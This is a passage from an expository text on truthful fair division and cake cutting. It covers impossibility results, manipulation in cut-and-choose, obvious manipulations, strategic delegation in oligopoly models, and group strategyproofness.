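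Bu and colleagues settled the general question by proving that no deterministic rule is both truthful and proportional for piecewise constant valuations, even if there are only two agents, each places some value on every part of the cake, and the rule may discard cake. The proof assumes that such a rule exists and examines what it would do in six cases. The table shows how much each agent values each quarter of the cake per unit of length, where ε is a very small number.

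| Case | First agent's values for L1, L2, R1, R2 | Second agent's values for L1, L2, R1, R2 | First agent must get | Second agent must get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | L1 and L2 | R1 and R2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | L1 and L2 | R1 and R2 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | L1 and R1 | L2 and R2 |
| 4 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | ε, ε, 1, 1 | L1 and R1 | L2 and R2 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | L1 and L2 | R1 and R2 |
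| 6 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | no possible share | no possible share |

The quarters need not be single stretches. The rule's allocations in cases 1 and 3 define the quarters, and the proof builds the other cases around those allocations.

1. Both agents value the whole cake evenly, so each must get half of its length. Call the first agent's half L and the second agent's half R.
2. The second agent cares almost only about R. The first agent still needs half the length, so the second can't get more than half. If the second adopted even values, it would get R, as in case 1. A truthful rule must therefore give it something just as good, and the only such share is R itself.
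3. The first agent values R at twice the rate of L. It can't get more than half the length, because an agent with even values in case 2 would then gain by adopting these values. Both agents need a large part of R, and the only division that gives each a proportional share splits L and R in half. Call the first agent's pieces L1 and R1, and the second agent's L2 and R2.
4. The first agent cares almost only about L1, with R1 a distant second. It again can't get more than half the length, for the same reason as in case 3. By adopting its values from case 3, it would get L1 and R1, which are its two favourite quarters, so the rule must give it exactly those.
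5. The first agent has even values and needs half the length. The second now likes L1 almost as much as R. By adopting its values from case 2, it would get R, which is still its favourite half, so the rule must give it R.
6. The first agent has its values from case 4 and the second has its values from case 5. The second can't get noticeably more than half of R, because otherwise the second agent in case 4 would gain by adopting these values. Half of R is worth only a third of the cake to it, so for a proportional share it also needs about half of L1. But if the first agent adopted even values, it would get all of L1, as in case 5. L1 is almost all it cares about, so a truthful rule must give it nearly all of L1. The rule can't satisfy both agents.

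The proof uses truthfulness seven times, each time comparing an agent's share with what the agent would get by adopting another valuation while its rival's report stays the same. Under any deterministic proportional rule that accepts piecewise constant valuations, at least one of these seven changes must therefore give an agent a share worth more by its original values.

Under maximum Nash welfare, for example, the first agent gains by changing its values from those in case 2 to those in case 3. With even values, it gets L, worth 0.5. If it changes to valuing R at twice the rate of L, it gets all of L and a quarter of R, worth 0.625 by its original values.

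Bu and colleagues also show that slightly weakening the fairness requirement doesn't help, because no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee each of two agents even 48.7 per cent of the cake's value. They leave open whether one could guarantee a smaller share. The limit doesn't apply to regions fixed in advance, which a rule can split evenly.

### Ways round the limit

Bu and colleagues find a truthful and envy-free rule for piecewise constant valuations that all rise, or all fall, from one end of the cake to the other. Their example is advertising space on a web page, where every advertiser prefers slots nearer the top, though some care more than others. When values rise from left to right, the rule takes the n agents in a fixed order. It cuts the cake wherever the first agent's reported density changes and gives that agent the leftmost 1/n of each stretch. It then cuts what remains wherever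 the second agent's reported density changes, gives that agent the leftmost 1/(n − 1) of each stretch, and continues in the same way through the other agents.

Suppose there are two agents, and the one who goes first values A at 0.25 and B at 0.75. If it is honest, it gets the left half of each region, worth 0.5. If it comes to value the whole cake evenly, the rule treats the cake as a single stretch and gives the agent the left half, which is A, worth only 0.25 by its original values. An honest agent gets exactly its fraction of every stretch's value. Changing the cuts can't get it more, because the left part of a stretch is never worth more per unit of length than the rest. But the rule isn't Pareto optimal, and Bu and colleagues prove that even for these valuations, a truthful and Pareto-optimal rule can't guarantee every agent any fixed fraction of a proportional share.

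Other work weakens the truthfulness requirement. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, count how many rivals' reports an agent must know before it can find a false report that might help it and can't hurt it. The count is zero for a first-price auction, where bidding a little less than one's value is always safe. If the winner instead pays a weighted average of its own bid and the second-highest, a bidder has to know every rival's bid. A high count discourages cautious agents who know little about their rivals from lying or changing their values. It doesn't stop an agent that already knows all its rivals' reports, as the first agent in the two-region example does.

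Lotteries also avoid the limit for indivisible goods, as the random even division does for cakes. Ma, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee*, give a lottery that guarantees every agent at least a sixth of its maximin share, whatever the draw. An agent's maximin share is the most it could be sure of getting if it sorted the goods into n bundles and received the worst one. Each agent names its n − 1 favourite goods, which raises its own chance of getting them and lowers everyone else's. Its report affects the expected value of what it receives only by raising its chances of getting the goods it names. By its original values, those increases are worth most if it names its original favourites, so coming to prefer other goods can't help it on average.

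Fairness may also be easier to achieve in typical cases than in the worst case. Halpern, Psomas and Zhang (2026), in *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations*, study indivisible items whose values to each agent are random. For two agents, they find strategyproof rules that achieve about 85 per cent of the highest possible total worth on average and are almost certain to be envy-free when there are many items. Another kind of rule achieves nearly all of the highest total for any number of agents, but honesty is then best only on average over rivals' possible values, so an agent that knows its rivals' actual values could still gain by changing its own.

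## Cut-and-choose and other step-by-step protocols

Under the rules so far, all agents report before anything is divided. In many familiar procedures, agents instead act in turn, seeing the earlier moves. A rival that moves early may base its move on what it expects the agent to do later, which depends on what the agent wants.

In cut-and-choose, the simplest of these procedures, one agent cuts the cake into two pieces and the other takes the piece it prefers. The cutter is supposed to make pieces it values equally. If it does, it gets exactly half the cake by its own valuation, and the chooser gets at least half by its own.

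### A cutter that knows what the chooser wants

Suppose the cutter values all parts of the cake equally, and the chooser wants only the leftmost quarter and values all parts of that quarter equally. An honest cutter cuts in the middle. The chooser takes the left half, which contains everything it wants, so the cutter gets 0.5 and the chooser gets 1.

A cutter that knows the chooser's values can do much better. In their work on division without discarding, Bei and colleagues have the cutter cut at 1/4, so that the chooser takes the leftmost quarter and leaves three-quarters of the cake. But the cutter can keep even more, because any cut to the right of 1/8 puts more than half of what the chooser wants in the left piece. If the cutter cuts at 0.13, the chooser values the left piece at 0.52 and the right piece at 0.48, so it takes the left piece and the cutter keeps 0.87 of the cake.

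The closer the cut comes to 1/8, the more the cutter keeps. At exactly 1/8 the chooser is indifferent, and the cutter gets 7/8 only if the chooser takes the left piece. *An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) shows that this difficulty with ties is general. Step-by-step protocols may have no exact equilibrium, but they always have approximate ones, in which no agent could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. The paper also notes that knowing the chooser's values reverses the usual advantage in cut-and-choose. The chooser often gets more than half when the cutter is honest, but an informed cutter leaves the chooser only half and usually gets more than half itself. The paper assumes that every agent knows the others' valuations, and defends this partly by arguing that past behaviour reveals a lot about what agents want.

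Now suppose the cutter sees the chooser's values change so that the chooser values the whole cake almost evenly, with 0.51 of the value in the left half and 0.49 in the right. The chooser now prefers the left piece only if the cut is to the right of about 0.490, so the cutter does best to cut at about 0.491 and keep the right piece. The chooser's share is worth barely more than 0.5 by its new values, but 1 by its original values, because it includes the whole leftmost quarter.

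A smaller change would have worked just as well. The table rounds each figure to the value it approaches as the cut moves towards the point where the chooser is indifferent between the two pieces.

| The chooser comes to want | Where the cutter cuts | Chooser's share by original values | Chooser's share by new values | Cutter's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leftmost quarter (no change) | Just right of 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
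| The leftmost three-eighths | Just right of 0.1875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.8125 |
| The left half | Just right of 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Everything, the left slightly more | Just left of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything, the right slightly more | Just right of 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the chooser takes the right piece, which contains nothing it originally wanted. So the direction of a very slight tilt determines whether the chooser gets everything or nothing by its original values.

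Changing its values can also get the chooser at most what it would have had from an honest cutter. The cutter can always secure half the cake by cutting at its own midpoint, so it will never leave the chooser a piece that the cutter values at more than half. The chooser's share therefore always lies within one of the two pieces that an honest cutter would have made.

### Refusing the small piece

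The original chooser would also like its whole quarter. Suppose it announces that it will take the left piece if the cut is at 0.49 or further right, and the right piece otherwise. If the cutter believes this, it does best to cut at 0.49 and keep 0.51.

But suppose the cutter cuts at 0.13 anyway. The chooser can take the left piece, worth 0.52 to it, or keep its word and take the right piece, worth 0.48. Keeping its word would reduce the cutter's share from 0.87 to 0.13, but the cut is already made, so the chooser would gain nothing. A cutter that knows the chooser's values expects it to take the left piece, and ignores the announcement.

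The announced strategy and a cut at 0.49 form an equilibrium, since each is a best reply to the other. Brânzei and colleagues also use a stricter test, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach. The announced strategy fails this test at the point where the cutter has cut at 0.13. With the slightly tilted values, refusing the left piece after that cut passes the test, because the chooser then prefers the right piece, valuing it at about 0.87 and the left piece at about 0.13.

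The original chooser would have lost only 0.04 by refusing, so other ways of binding itself might also work. It could sign a contract that fines it more than that for accepting a small piece, or send a delegate with the tilted values. It could also ask to do the cutting. It would then cut at 0.49, and the other agent would take the larger piece on the right, leaving the original chooser with the left piece, which would again be worth 1 to it.

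All of the chooser's gain comes from the cutter's response to the change. If the cutter doesn't notice the change and cuts at 0.13, the changed chooser takes the right piece, worth 0.48 by its original values, instead of the left piece, worth 0.52. A lie can have the same effect as a change if the cutter believes it. If the chooser pretends to want the whole left half, the cutter cuts slightly to the right of 1/4, and the chooser can then take the left piece without revealing the lie.

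### What new values do for the cutter

The chooser picks a piece based on where the cut is, whatever the cutter's reasons for cutting there. The cutter gets the right piece if it cuts to the right of 1/8, and the left piece if it cuts to the left. The original cutter could have made any cut that a changed cutter makes, and would have kept the same piece. So new values can't get the cutter more than its own best cut, just right of 1/8. The one exception is a cut at exactly 1/8, where the chooser is indifferent and might decide based on its feelings about the cutter's values. The cutter gains very little from this, because it can avoid the tie by moving the cut slightly.

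New values can still help a cutter that insists on following instructions. Suppose its values change so that it puts half of its value on the stretch from 0 to 0.13 and half on the rest. An honest cut then falls at 0.13, and the cutter's share is worth 0.87 by its original values but only 0.5 by its new ones. As with the delegate who bid 81 for the bicycle, the change only makes up for the agent's unwillingness to misrepresent its values. Brânzei and Miltersen, in *Equilibrium Analysis in Cake Cutting*, note that classical protocols commonly have this weakness, in that the result need not be an equilibrium when all the agents follow instructions.

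Longer protocols combine the same two moves. Goldberg and Iaru (2021), in *Equivalence of Models of Cake-Cutting Protocols*, represent them as trees in which an agent at each branching point either makes a cut or chooses how to continue, and each path ends in a division. Brânzei and colleagues show that if such a protocol is proportional, every equilibrium also gives strategic agents at least a proportional share, apart from the small error in approximate equilibria, because an agent getting less could go back to following the instructions. This limits how much a rival's change of values can harm an agent, and it is why the cutter never falls below 0.5 in the table. But for an agent that changes its own values, the guarantee applies to the values it holds when it plays. The chooser that came to prefer the right side got its guaranteed half by its new values and nothing by its original ones.

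### Reports made in turn

A strategyproof rule can also lose some of its protection when agents report one after another. One example is the rule for piecewise uniform valuations, which serves the group with the smallest average demand first. Suppose the first agent values the whole cake evenly and the second wants only the left half. If both are honest, the second gets the left half and the first gets the right half, which it values at 0.5.

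Suppose the first agent reports first, in public. The second has committed to claiming only the first quarter of the cake if the first agent claims the other three-quarters, and to reporting honestly otherwise. If the first agent honestly claims the whole cake, it gets 0.5. If it leaves out the first quarter, the claims don't overlap, so each agent gets everything it claimed, and the first agent's share is worth 0.75 by its original values. Honesty is therefore no longer a dominant strategy, and an honest first agent would gain 0.25 if it really stopped wanting the first quarter. The proof for fixed reports does not apply because the second agent's report changes from the left half to the first quarter, even though its strategy is fixed.

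The second agent would do better to break this promise. Once the first agent has claimed the right-hand three-quarters, an honest report would still get the second agent the whole left half, worth 1 to it, while the promised report gets it only 0.5. It might keep the promise because of a bribe or an alliance, but if it cares only about its share, it will report honestly whatever the first agent has claimed. The first agent then does best by reporting honestly too.

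In this case, truth-telling is an ex post equilibrium, meaning that each agent does best to be honest whatever the others' valuations are, provided the others report honestly. A dominant strategy would be best whatever the others reported. Honesty is still a dominant strategy for the last agent to report, because nobody is left to react. Earlier agents have to rely on later ones not to make their reports depend on what they have seen.

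Commitments could also favour the last agent. Suppose the first agent to report wants only the left half and the second values everything evenly. Honest reporting would give the second agent 0.5. The second agent threatens to claim only the left half unless the first claims no more than the stretch from 0 to 0.26. If the first agent gives in, it gets 0.52 and the second gets 0.74. If the first agent defies the threat and the second carries it out, they split the left half and the first gets 0.5. But carrying out the threat would reduce the second agent's share to 0.25, so the first agent has no reason to believe it.

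In cut-and-choose, adopting new values made an empty threat credible, but it can't do so when agents report in turn under a strategyproof rule. Whatever piecewise uniform valuation the second agent adopts, its best reply to any earlier claim is to report that valuation honestly. The first agent expects this, so it does best to report honestly too, and its report doesn't depend on the second agent's values. The second agent therefore faces a fixed rival and gains nothing by changing its values. To make a threat credible, it would have to value carrying out the threat itself, which a valuation of shares cannot express.

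Honest reporting is a dominant strategy again if no agent sees another's report before sending its own, even if they report at different times. Salman and colleagues' protocol computes the division from secret fragments of the reports. If fewer than half of the servers collude, neither the agents nor the servers learn anything except the final division. The protocol can also show each agent only its own piece. Even so, the first agent might want to show the second what it claimed, to collect something the second had promised in return. Preventing this also requires that agents be unable to prove to each other what they reported.

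Sealing the reports doesn't stop the chooser from gaining by changing its values in cut-and-choose. Suppose both agents submit sealed valuations, and the rule cuts at the cutter's reported midpoint and gives the chooser whichever piece the chooser reports valuing more. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy for the chooser, but the cutter's best report still depends on what it expects the chooser to report. If the cutter learns of the chooser's new values before sealing its own report, it will aim for a cut at 0.491 instead of 0.13, and the chooser gains as before.

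### Protocols that ask questions

Computer scientists usually describe step-by-step protocols as a series of questions. *How to Cut a Cake Before the Party Ends* (Kurokawa, Lai and Procaccia, 2013) uses the standard Robertson–Webb model, which allows two kinds of question. In a cut query, an agent marks the point at which a piece starting from a given place reaches a given value. In an evaluation query, an agent says what a given piece is worth to it. Cut-and-choose needs one of each. The cutter marks its midpoint, and the chooser says what the left piece is worth to it.

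Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*, allow an agent to answer falsely but require its answers to be consistent with each other. If an agent has said that everything to the right of 0.3 is worthless, it can't later put its midpoint at 0.6. A lying agent therefore always gives the same answers as an honest agent with some other valuation would, so here too any lie that benefits an agent is matched by a change of values that benefits it.

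Such lies are almost unavoidable. Brânzei and Miltersen, in *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting*, prove that under mild technical conditions, a deterministic strategyproof protocol for two agents in this model must give the entire cake to the same agent every time. With more than two agents, there is always one that gets nothing. They have presented the theorem for "hungry" agents, who place some value on every part of the cake.

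The two-agent case gives a rough idea of why. Menon and Larson explain that in Brânzei and Miltersen's version of the model, the agents' answers determine every cut. Each boundary between the two agents' shares therefore comes from an answer that one of them gave, and that agent would like to push the boundary into its rival's share, because a hungry agent values even a sliver of cake. The protocol can remove this incentive by giving one agent the whole cake, which leaves no boundary. With three agents, it can instead have the third cut the cake and get nothing, while the first chooses a piece and the second takes the other. A complete proof must also cover protocols that change who gets which piece when a boundary moves.

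The theorem is consistent with the earlier rule that halved regions A and B whatever the agents reported, because that rule makes its own cuts at points fixed in advance, which this version of the model does not allow. The theorem also does not cover randomised protocols. Brânzei and Miltersen give some that are truthful in expectation and come close to fairness, much like the random even division.

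Kurokawa and colleagues had earlier proved a narrower result for piecewise constant valuations. Let k be the total number of points at which the agents' densities change. No strategyproof and envy-free protocol can keep the number of questions below a limit that depends only on k and the number of agents n. Without requiring strategyproofness, they give an envy-free protocol that needs at most on the order of n⁶k ln k questions, even if the densities are linear between those points.

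*A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) gives an envy-free protocol that needs at most on the order of n⁶ log n questions for any valuations. Most researchers once believed that no envy-free protocol for unrestricted valuations could have a limit on questions that depended on n alone. Agents may still gain by answering the questions falsely.

These results do not apply to the truthful rule for piecewise uniform valuations, because it receives whole valuations. A finite list of questions reveals only part of a valuation, as Kurokawa and colleagues show with an argument about Pareto optimality. Suppose every agent answers as if it valued the cake evenly. When the protocol stops, some agent receives a stretch that no question divided. That agent might value one part of the stretch at nothing and the part beside it at twice the usual amount, and still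 have given the same answers. A Pareto-optimal division would give the worthless part to someone else, but the answers do not reveal where it is. For piecewise uniform valuations, they show that a protocol with a limited number of questions cannot be Pareto optimal either. They conclude that such a protocol essentially cannot reproduce the truthful rule, with the caveat that the rule may discard cake.

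Some protocols at least limit the gain. Menon and Larson modify a protocol by Even and Paz. In the original, each agent marks the point that halves the cake by its own values, a cut near the middle mark splits the agents into two groups, and each group divides its side the same way. The modified version is proportional, and with two agents, neither a lie nor an honest agent's change of values can gain more than a quarter of the cake's value against a fixed rival. In cut-and-choose, a cutter can gain almost half if the rival wants only a tiny piece at one end.

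### Obvious manipulations

A protocol that can't rule out every profitable lie might at least rule out those that are easy to find. Ortega and Segal-Halevi adapt a standard that Troyan and Morrill proposed for rules in which participants report their whole valuations. A profitable lie is obvious if, across all the valuations rivals might have, its best outcome is better than honesty's best outcome or its worst is better than honesty's worst. A protocol with no obvious lies is "not obviously manipulable".

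Cut-and-choose fails this test. An honest cutter always gets 0.5, but a cutter who values the cake evenly and cuts at 0.13 gets 0.87 if the chooser takes the left piece. A protocol called "leftmost leaves" passes. All n agents simultaneously mark the point where the piece to the left is worth 1/n of the cake to them. The agent with the leftmost mark takes the piece up to its mark and leaves, and the others divide the rest in the same way. An honest agent gets 1/n at worst and almost the entire cake at best, when its rivals all leave with tiny pieces, so no lie can improve on either extreme.

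Under leftmost leaves, an agent that wants only the leftmost quarter can still gain by changing its values, even though its rival does not react. The next table shows what the agent gets from different marks against one rival. The figures measure its share by its original values, and the best and worst cases are limits that some shares approach but never reach.

| The agent's mark | Worst case | Best case | Against a rival with even values |
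|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (honest) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the rival marks 0.5 and the agent comes to want the whole left half, the agent honestly marks 0.25 and takes everything it originally wanted. If the rival marks 0.24 instead, the rival takes almost all of the leftmost quarter. The standard therefore offers some protection against a change of values when the agent knows nothing about its rivals and judges only by extreme outcomes. An agent that must change its values long before the division may well be in that position, but an agent that knows where its rival will mark is not.

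Ortega and Segal-Halevi prove that maximum Nash welfare also passes the test because it is proportional and Pareto optimal. Proportionality guarantees an honest agent at least 1/n. If a liar's rivals all share its true valuation, each of them gets at least 1/n, which leaves the liar at most 1/n by that valuation. Pareto optimality gives an honest agent nearly everything when its rivals want only a tiny part of the cake, so no lie has a better best case. Even so, the first agent in the two-region example gained almost a quarter of the cake's value by changing its values.

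Whether a protocol passes can depend on small differences in timing. Leftmost leaves gives honest agents the same shares as an older procedure by Dubins and Spanier, in which a knife moves from left to right until an agent stops it and takes the piece on the left. With two agents, an honest agent stops the knife at its own midpoint. By then it knows that its rival has not stopped the knife, so it gets only 0.5 by being honest and might get more by waiting. Waiting is therefore an obvious lie. Under leftmost leaves, the agents have no such information when they make their first marks.

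People do seem to lie less when the gain from lying is less obvious. Ortega and Segal-Halevi cite a laboratory experiment they ran with Kyropoulou. Participants were truthful 44 per cent of the time under protocols that pass the test and 31 per cent under those that fail it. The Selfridge-Conway protocol, a well-known envy-free protocol for three agents, fails the test but produced about as much honesty as those that pass. Ortega and Segal-Halevi have no explanation for this.

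The test compares honest and false answers against rivals who answer according to their own valuations, so it does not cover rivals that adapt to an agent's new values. In cut-and-choose, the chooser has no profitable lie after the cut. Yet the chooser doubled the worth of its share by changing its values where the cutter could see.

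## When rivals respond to changed values

The chooser in cut-and-choose gained from new values only because the cutter noticed them and moved the cut. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game of the kind it studies, some distortion of a player's objective raises that player's true payoff once rivals respond.

### Direct and indirect effects

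In these games each player picks from a continuous range, such as a price or a quantity, and payoffs vary smoothly with the choices. A player has a true payoff π but acts to maximise π + B. The distortion B depends on a number t and is zero when t is zero. For example, B might be t times the rival's payoff, in which case a positive t means altruism and a negative t means spite. Heifetz and colleagues measure any gain by π, which represents the player's original values.

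Let x be the player's equilibrium choice and y its rival's. Starting from no distortion, a small increase in t changes the true payoff at the rate

(∂π/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂π/∂y)(dy/dt).

The first product is the direct effect, which comes from the change in the player's own behaviour. It is zero because an undistorted player has already chosen the x that maximises π against y, so a small change in x has almost no effect on π. The second product is the indirect effect, which comes from the rival's response and is usually not zero. When it isn't, a small t of the same sign helps the player.

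"Almost every" here means that exceptions exist, but a game and a distortion drawn at random have zero probability of being one, just as a dart has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line. Heifetz and colleagues conclude that if players with higher true payoffs multiply, undistorted players will not take over the population.

Games with dominant strategies are among the exceptions. If the rival has one best choice whatever the player does, then dy/dt is zero and the indirect effect disappears too. Only the direct effect remains, and it can never be positive, however large the distortion. One of their own examples shows the change. Each player's true payoff is (1 − by − x)x, and an overconfident player adds tx to it. The number b measures how much the players affect each other, and the distortion that survives evolution is

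t = b² / (4 + 2b − b²).

At b = 0.5 this is about 0.05. At b = 0 each player's best choice is 1/2 whatever the other does, and the surviving distortion is zero. A strategyproof rule is designed to create this unusual case. The theorem also doesn't cover games with finitely many choices, where a slight change of values may have no effect. For example, an heir who picks one of three fields will usually pick the same one after a slight change of taste.

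### Managers who want to sell

The best-known application is Cournot competition, in which two firms sell the same product and choose their quantities, x and y, at the same time. Suppose the price is 1 − x − y and production costs nothing. The first firm earns (1 − x − y)x, so its best reply to y is (1 − y)/2. In equilibrium, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9.

Now let the first owner hire a manager who acts as though every unit sold were worth an extra s, and let the rival know this. The first firm then produces (1 + 2s)/3 and the second cuts back to (1 − s)/3. The owner's profit is

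(1 − s)(1 + 2s)/9,

which is largest at s = 1/4.

| First manager's bonus | Second manager's bonus | Quantities | First owner's profit | Second owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/9, about 0.111 | 1/9, about 0.111 |
| 1/4 | None | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/8, or 0.125 | 1/16, about 0.063 |
| 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 and 2/5 | 2/25, or 0.08 | 2/25, or 0.08 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/12 and 5/12 | 5/72, about 0.069 | 5/72, about 0.069 |

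With a very small bonus, s = 0.01, the owner loses 0.000025 if the rival stays at 1/3, because the owner's manager produces slightly too much. If the rival responds, the owner instead gains about 0.0011.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, explain the gain as a form of leadership. The bonus commits the first firm to a large output before its rival decides, so the rival does best to produce less. Managers in their model are paid partly on profit and partly on sales revenue, which makes them act as if production cost less than it does. A bonus per unit has the same effect.

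The second owner can also do this. When both hire managers, each owner sets a bonus of 1/5, the best response to the other's, and earns 2/25 (0.08), less than if neither had hired one. An owner that dropped its bonus while its rival kept one would earn only about 0.071, so neither wants to stop alone.

The gain disappears against a fixed rival. Fershtman and Judd consider an owner who orders its manager to produce the Cournot quantity, 1/3, no matter what. The other owner can't push this manager into producing less, so it does best to produce 1/3 too. Both owners would prefer this outcome to profits of 2/25 each, but Fershtman and Judd doubt that owners would give such rigid orders when demand is uncertain, because managers need room to adjust.

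If firms compete on price, the useful distortion reverses. Suppose each of two firms sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Without distortions, both charge 2/3 and earn about 0.444. If one owner penalises its manager by about 0.09 per unit sold, the manager charges more and the rival raises its price in response. The owner's profit rises to 0.446 and the rival's to 0.460. If both owners do this, each earns about 0.463. Distorting managers' goals can therefore leave every owner worse off or better off, depending on how rivals respond. Fershtman and Judd show that the distortion fades away in the quantity game when there are many firms.

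### The laboratory test

Huck, Müller and Normann (2000) tested the quantity game on 72 students in Berlin in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*. Each firm had one owner and one manager. In each of 15 "years", the owners chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one that added a sales bonus, set at the level theory predicts. Everyone saw the contracts, and then the managers chose among four quantities. One version kept the same two firms together throughout. The other two matched firms anew each year, one with four rounds of production per contract and the other with a single round.

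In theory, an owner earns more with the bonus contract whatever the other owner does. But the students chose it in only 18, 16 and 27 per cent of cases in the three versions. The owners' average earnings explain these low rates.

| | Neither uses the bonus | Only one does: owner with it | Only one does: owner without it | Both use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 400 | 450 | 260 | 290 |
| Same rival throughout | 416 | 293 | 272 | 253 |
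| New rival each year, four rounds | 414 | 332 | 295 | 265 |
| New rival each year, one round | 358 | 343 | 259 | 238 |

Theory predicted that an owner that introduced the bonus alone would gain 50 points, because the rival managers would cut their output to 16. Instead, the rival managers produced between about 21 and 23 on average, and the owner lost between 15 and 123 points. Given that behaviour, the owners were right to avoid the bonus.

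Huck and colleagues suggest that the rival managers disliked earning less than their opponents and gave up some money to prevent it. In that case, the rivals had distorted objectives of their own, which made them less likely to give way. The experiment used identical firms and restricted owners to two contracts, and Huck and colleagues think the theory might do better where unequal costs make unequal earnings unavoidable. Still, the experiment shows that an agent planning to change its values needs to know how its rivals will respond, which may not be the response that maximizes their profits.

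### When rivals can't see the delegate's incentives

Suppose the rival in the quantity game believes that the first manager has a bonus of 1/4, but can't see the contract. The rival produces 1/4. The owner would then do best to cancel the bonus secretly, produce 3/8 and earn about 0.141 instead of 0.125. A rival that foresees this won't cut its output, so both firms return to 1/3. Because the rival can't see the contract, changing it doesn't affect the rival's output, and against a fixed output the owner does best to give the manager the owner's true objective.

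Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, makes this argument in general. If everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between an owner and a manager, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort, hidden contracts can't change equilibrium outcomes. But these conditions often fail, and Katz adds that a contract term written for another purpose, such as sharing risk, may then commit the manager in dealings with rivals.

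In the overconfidence example, Heifetz and colleagues find that distortions survive even when each player observes the other's distortion with a limited random error. They also cite models in which rivals can't observe distortions at all, and in those models undistorted players do best.

Rivals may also learn something simply from seeing that an agent has sent a delegate. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates this with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The first player proposes either $5 for itself and $1 for the second player, or the reverse. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The second player would accept $1, so the first offers $1.

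Now the second player can hire a delegate at a total cost of, say, $1. A tough contract pays the delegate only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, while a weak contract pays for accepting either. The first player sees the delegate but not the contract, and does best to make the high offer if it thinks the chance of a tough contract is at least 4/5. It has good reason to think so, because the second player would not pay a weak delegate to accept $1 that it could accept itself for free. The second player therefore hires a tough delegate and ends up with $4.

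Another equilibrium exists, in which the second player hires nobody because the first would assume that any delegate was weak. Koçkesen and Ok argue that this belief is unreasonable. They prove that if such beliefs are ruled out, delegates are cheap and contracts can't be renegotiated, an agent will delegate whenever the original game has a second equilibrium that is better for the agent and in which its rival responds sensibly. The quantity game has only one equilibrium, so a delegate with hidden instructions has no better one to bring about. Cut-and-choose has a better equilibrium for the chooser, in which it threatens to refuse a small piece. The same reasoning suggests that a chooser could make this threat believable by visibly hiring a delegate, even if the cutter never saw the instructions.

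### Several equally good reports

Under a strategyproof rule, rivals have no such reason to respond, though they may still choose among several equally good reports. *Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments* (Mizukami and Wakayama, 2006) gives an example with two traders. One owns six units of a first good and four of a second, and the other owns four and six. The rule swaps their holdings if both report certain preferences, and otherwise each keeps their own. When both really have those preferences, the swap benefits the first trader and makes no difference to the second. The second trader therefore loses nothing by blocking the swap with a false report, and both the true report and the false one are dominant strategies.

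Suppose the second trader allows the swap only if it approves of the first trader's other values. The first trader could then gain by changing those values, as long as it still reports wanting the swap. Mizukami and Wakayama note that people in experiments sometimes choose a spiteful strategy when several strategies are equally good for them.

They call the condition that closes this gap quasi-strong-non-bossiness. It requires that if switching from one report to another never affects an agent's own welfare, whatever the others report, the switch must not change the outcome. Breaking the tie between the two reports can sometimes repair a rule that lacks this property. In the example, the designer gives the first trader an extra message that it never has reason to send. If the first trader did send it, the second trader's false report would leave the second trader worse off, so the false report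 is no longer dominant.

### Changing together

A rival might also change its values in response. In the two-region example, under the rule that serves the tightest group first, the first agent gets B, worth 0.5, and the second gets A. Suppose the first agent stops wanting the left half of A, and the second, influenced by this, comes to want only that half. The first agent then gets B and the right half of A, worth 0.75 by its original values. The second agent's share falls from 1 to 0.5 by its original values, so it would not make this change to improve its share, though tastes do spread between people who know each other.

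Two agents may also agree to change their values together, and under some strategyproof rules both can gain. One such rule is partial allocation, which withholds part of each agent's share according to how much that agent's presence harms the others.

| | Second agent keeps its values | Second agent comes to want only B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent keeps its values | 0.25 each | First 0.5, second 0.25 |
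| First agent comes to want only A | First 0.25, second 0.5 | 0.5 each |

All these figures use the agents' original values. If neither agent changes, the rule withholds half of each share, as it did with the flour. If the first agent changes to want only A, its own result stays at 0.25, as expected under a strategyproof rule, but the second agent's result doubles because the two no longer compete. If both change, both shares double. Neither agent gains by its own change, so each depends on the other to change, which the other can do without loss.

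Group strategyproofness rules this out. Aziz and Ye call a rule group strategyproof if no group of agents can misreport so that every member does at least as well as before and at least one does better. The weak version rules out only misreports that make every member better off. As with a single agent, the definitions also cover honest agents that change their values together. Partial allocation fails even the weak version.

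Aziz and Ye prove that the tightest-group rule has the full property for piecewise uniform valuations. Maximum Nash welfare, which gives the same divisions for these valuations, has it too. Both results require the rule to discard any cake that nobody wants. Part of the reason is that these divisions are Pareto optimal, so all the agents together can't find another division that helps one of them and hurts none. The theorem also rules out a smaller group gaining at the expense of outsiders.

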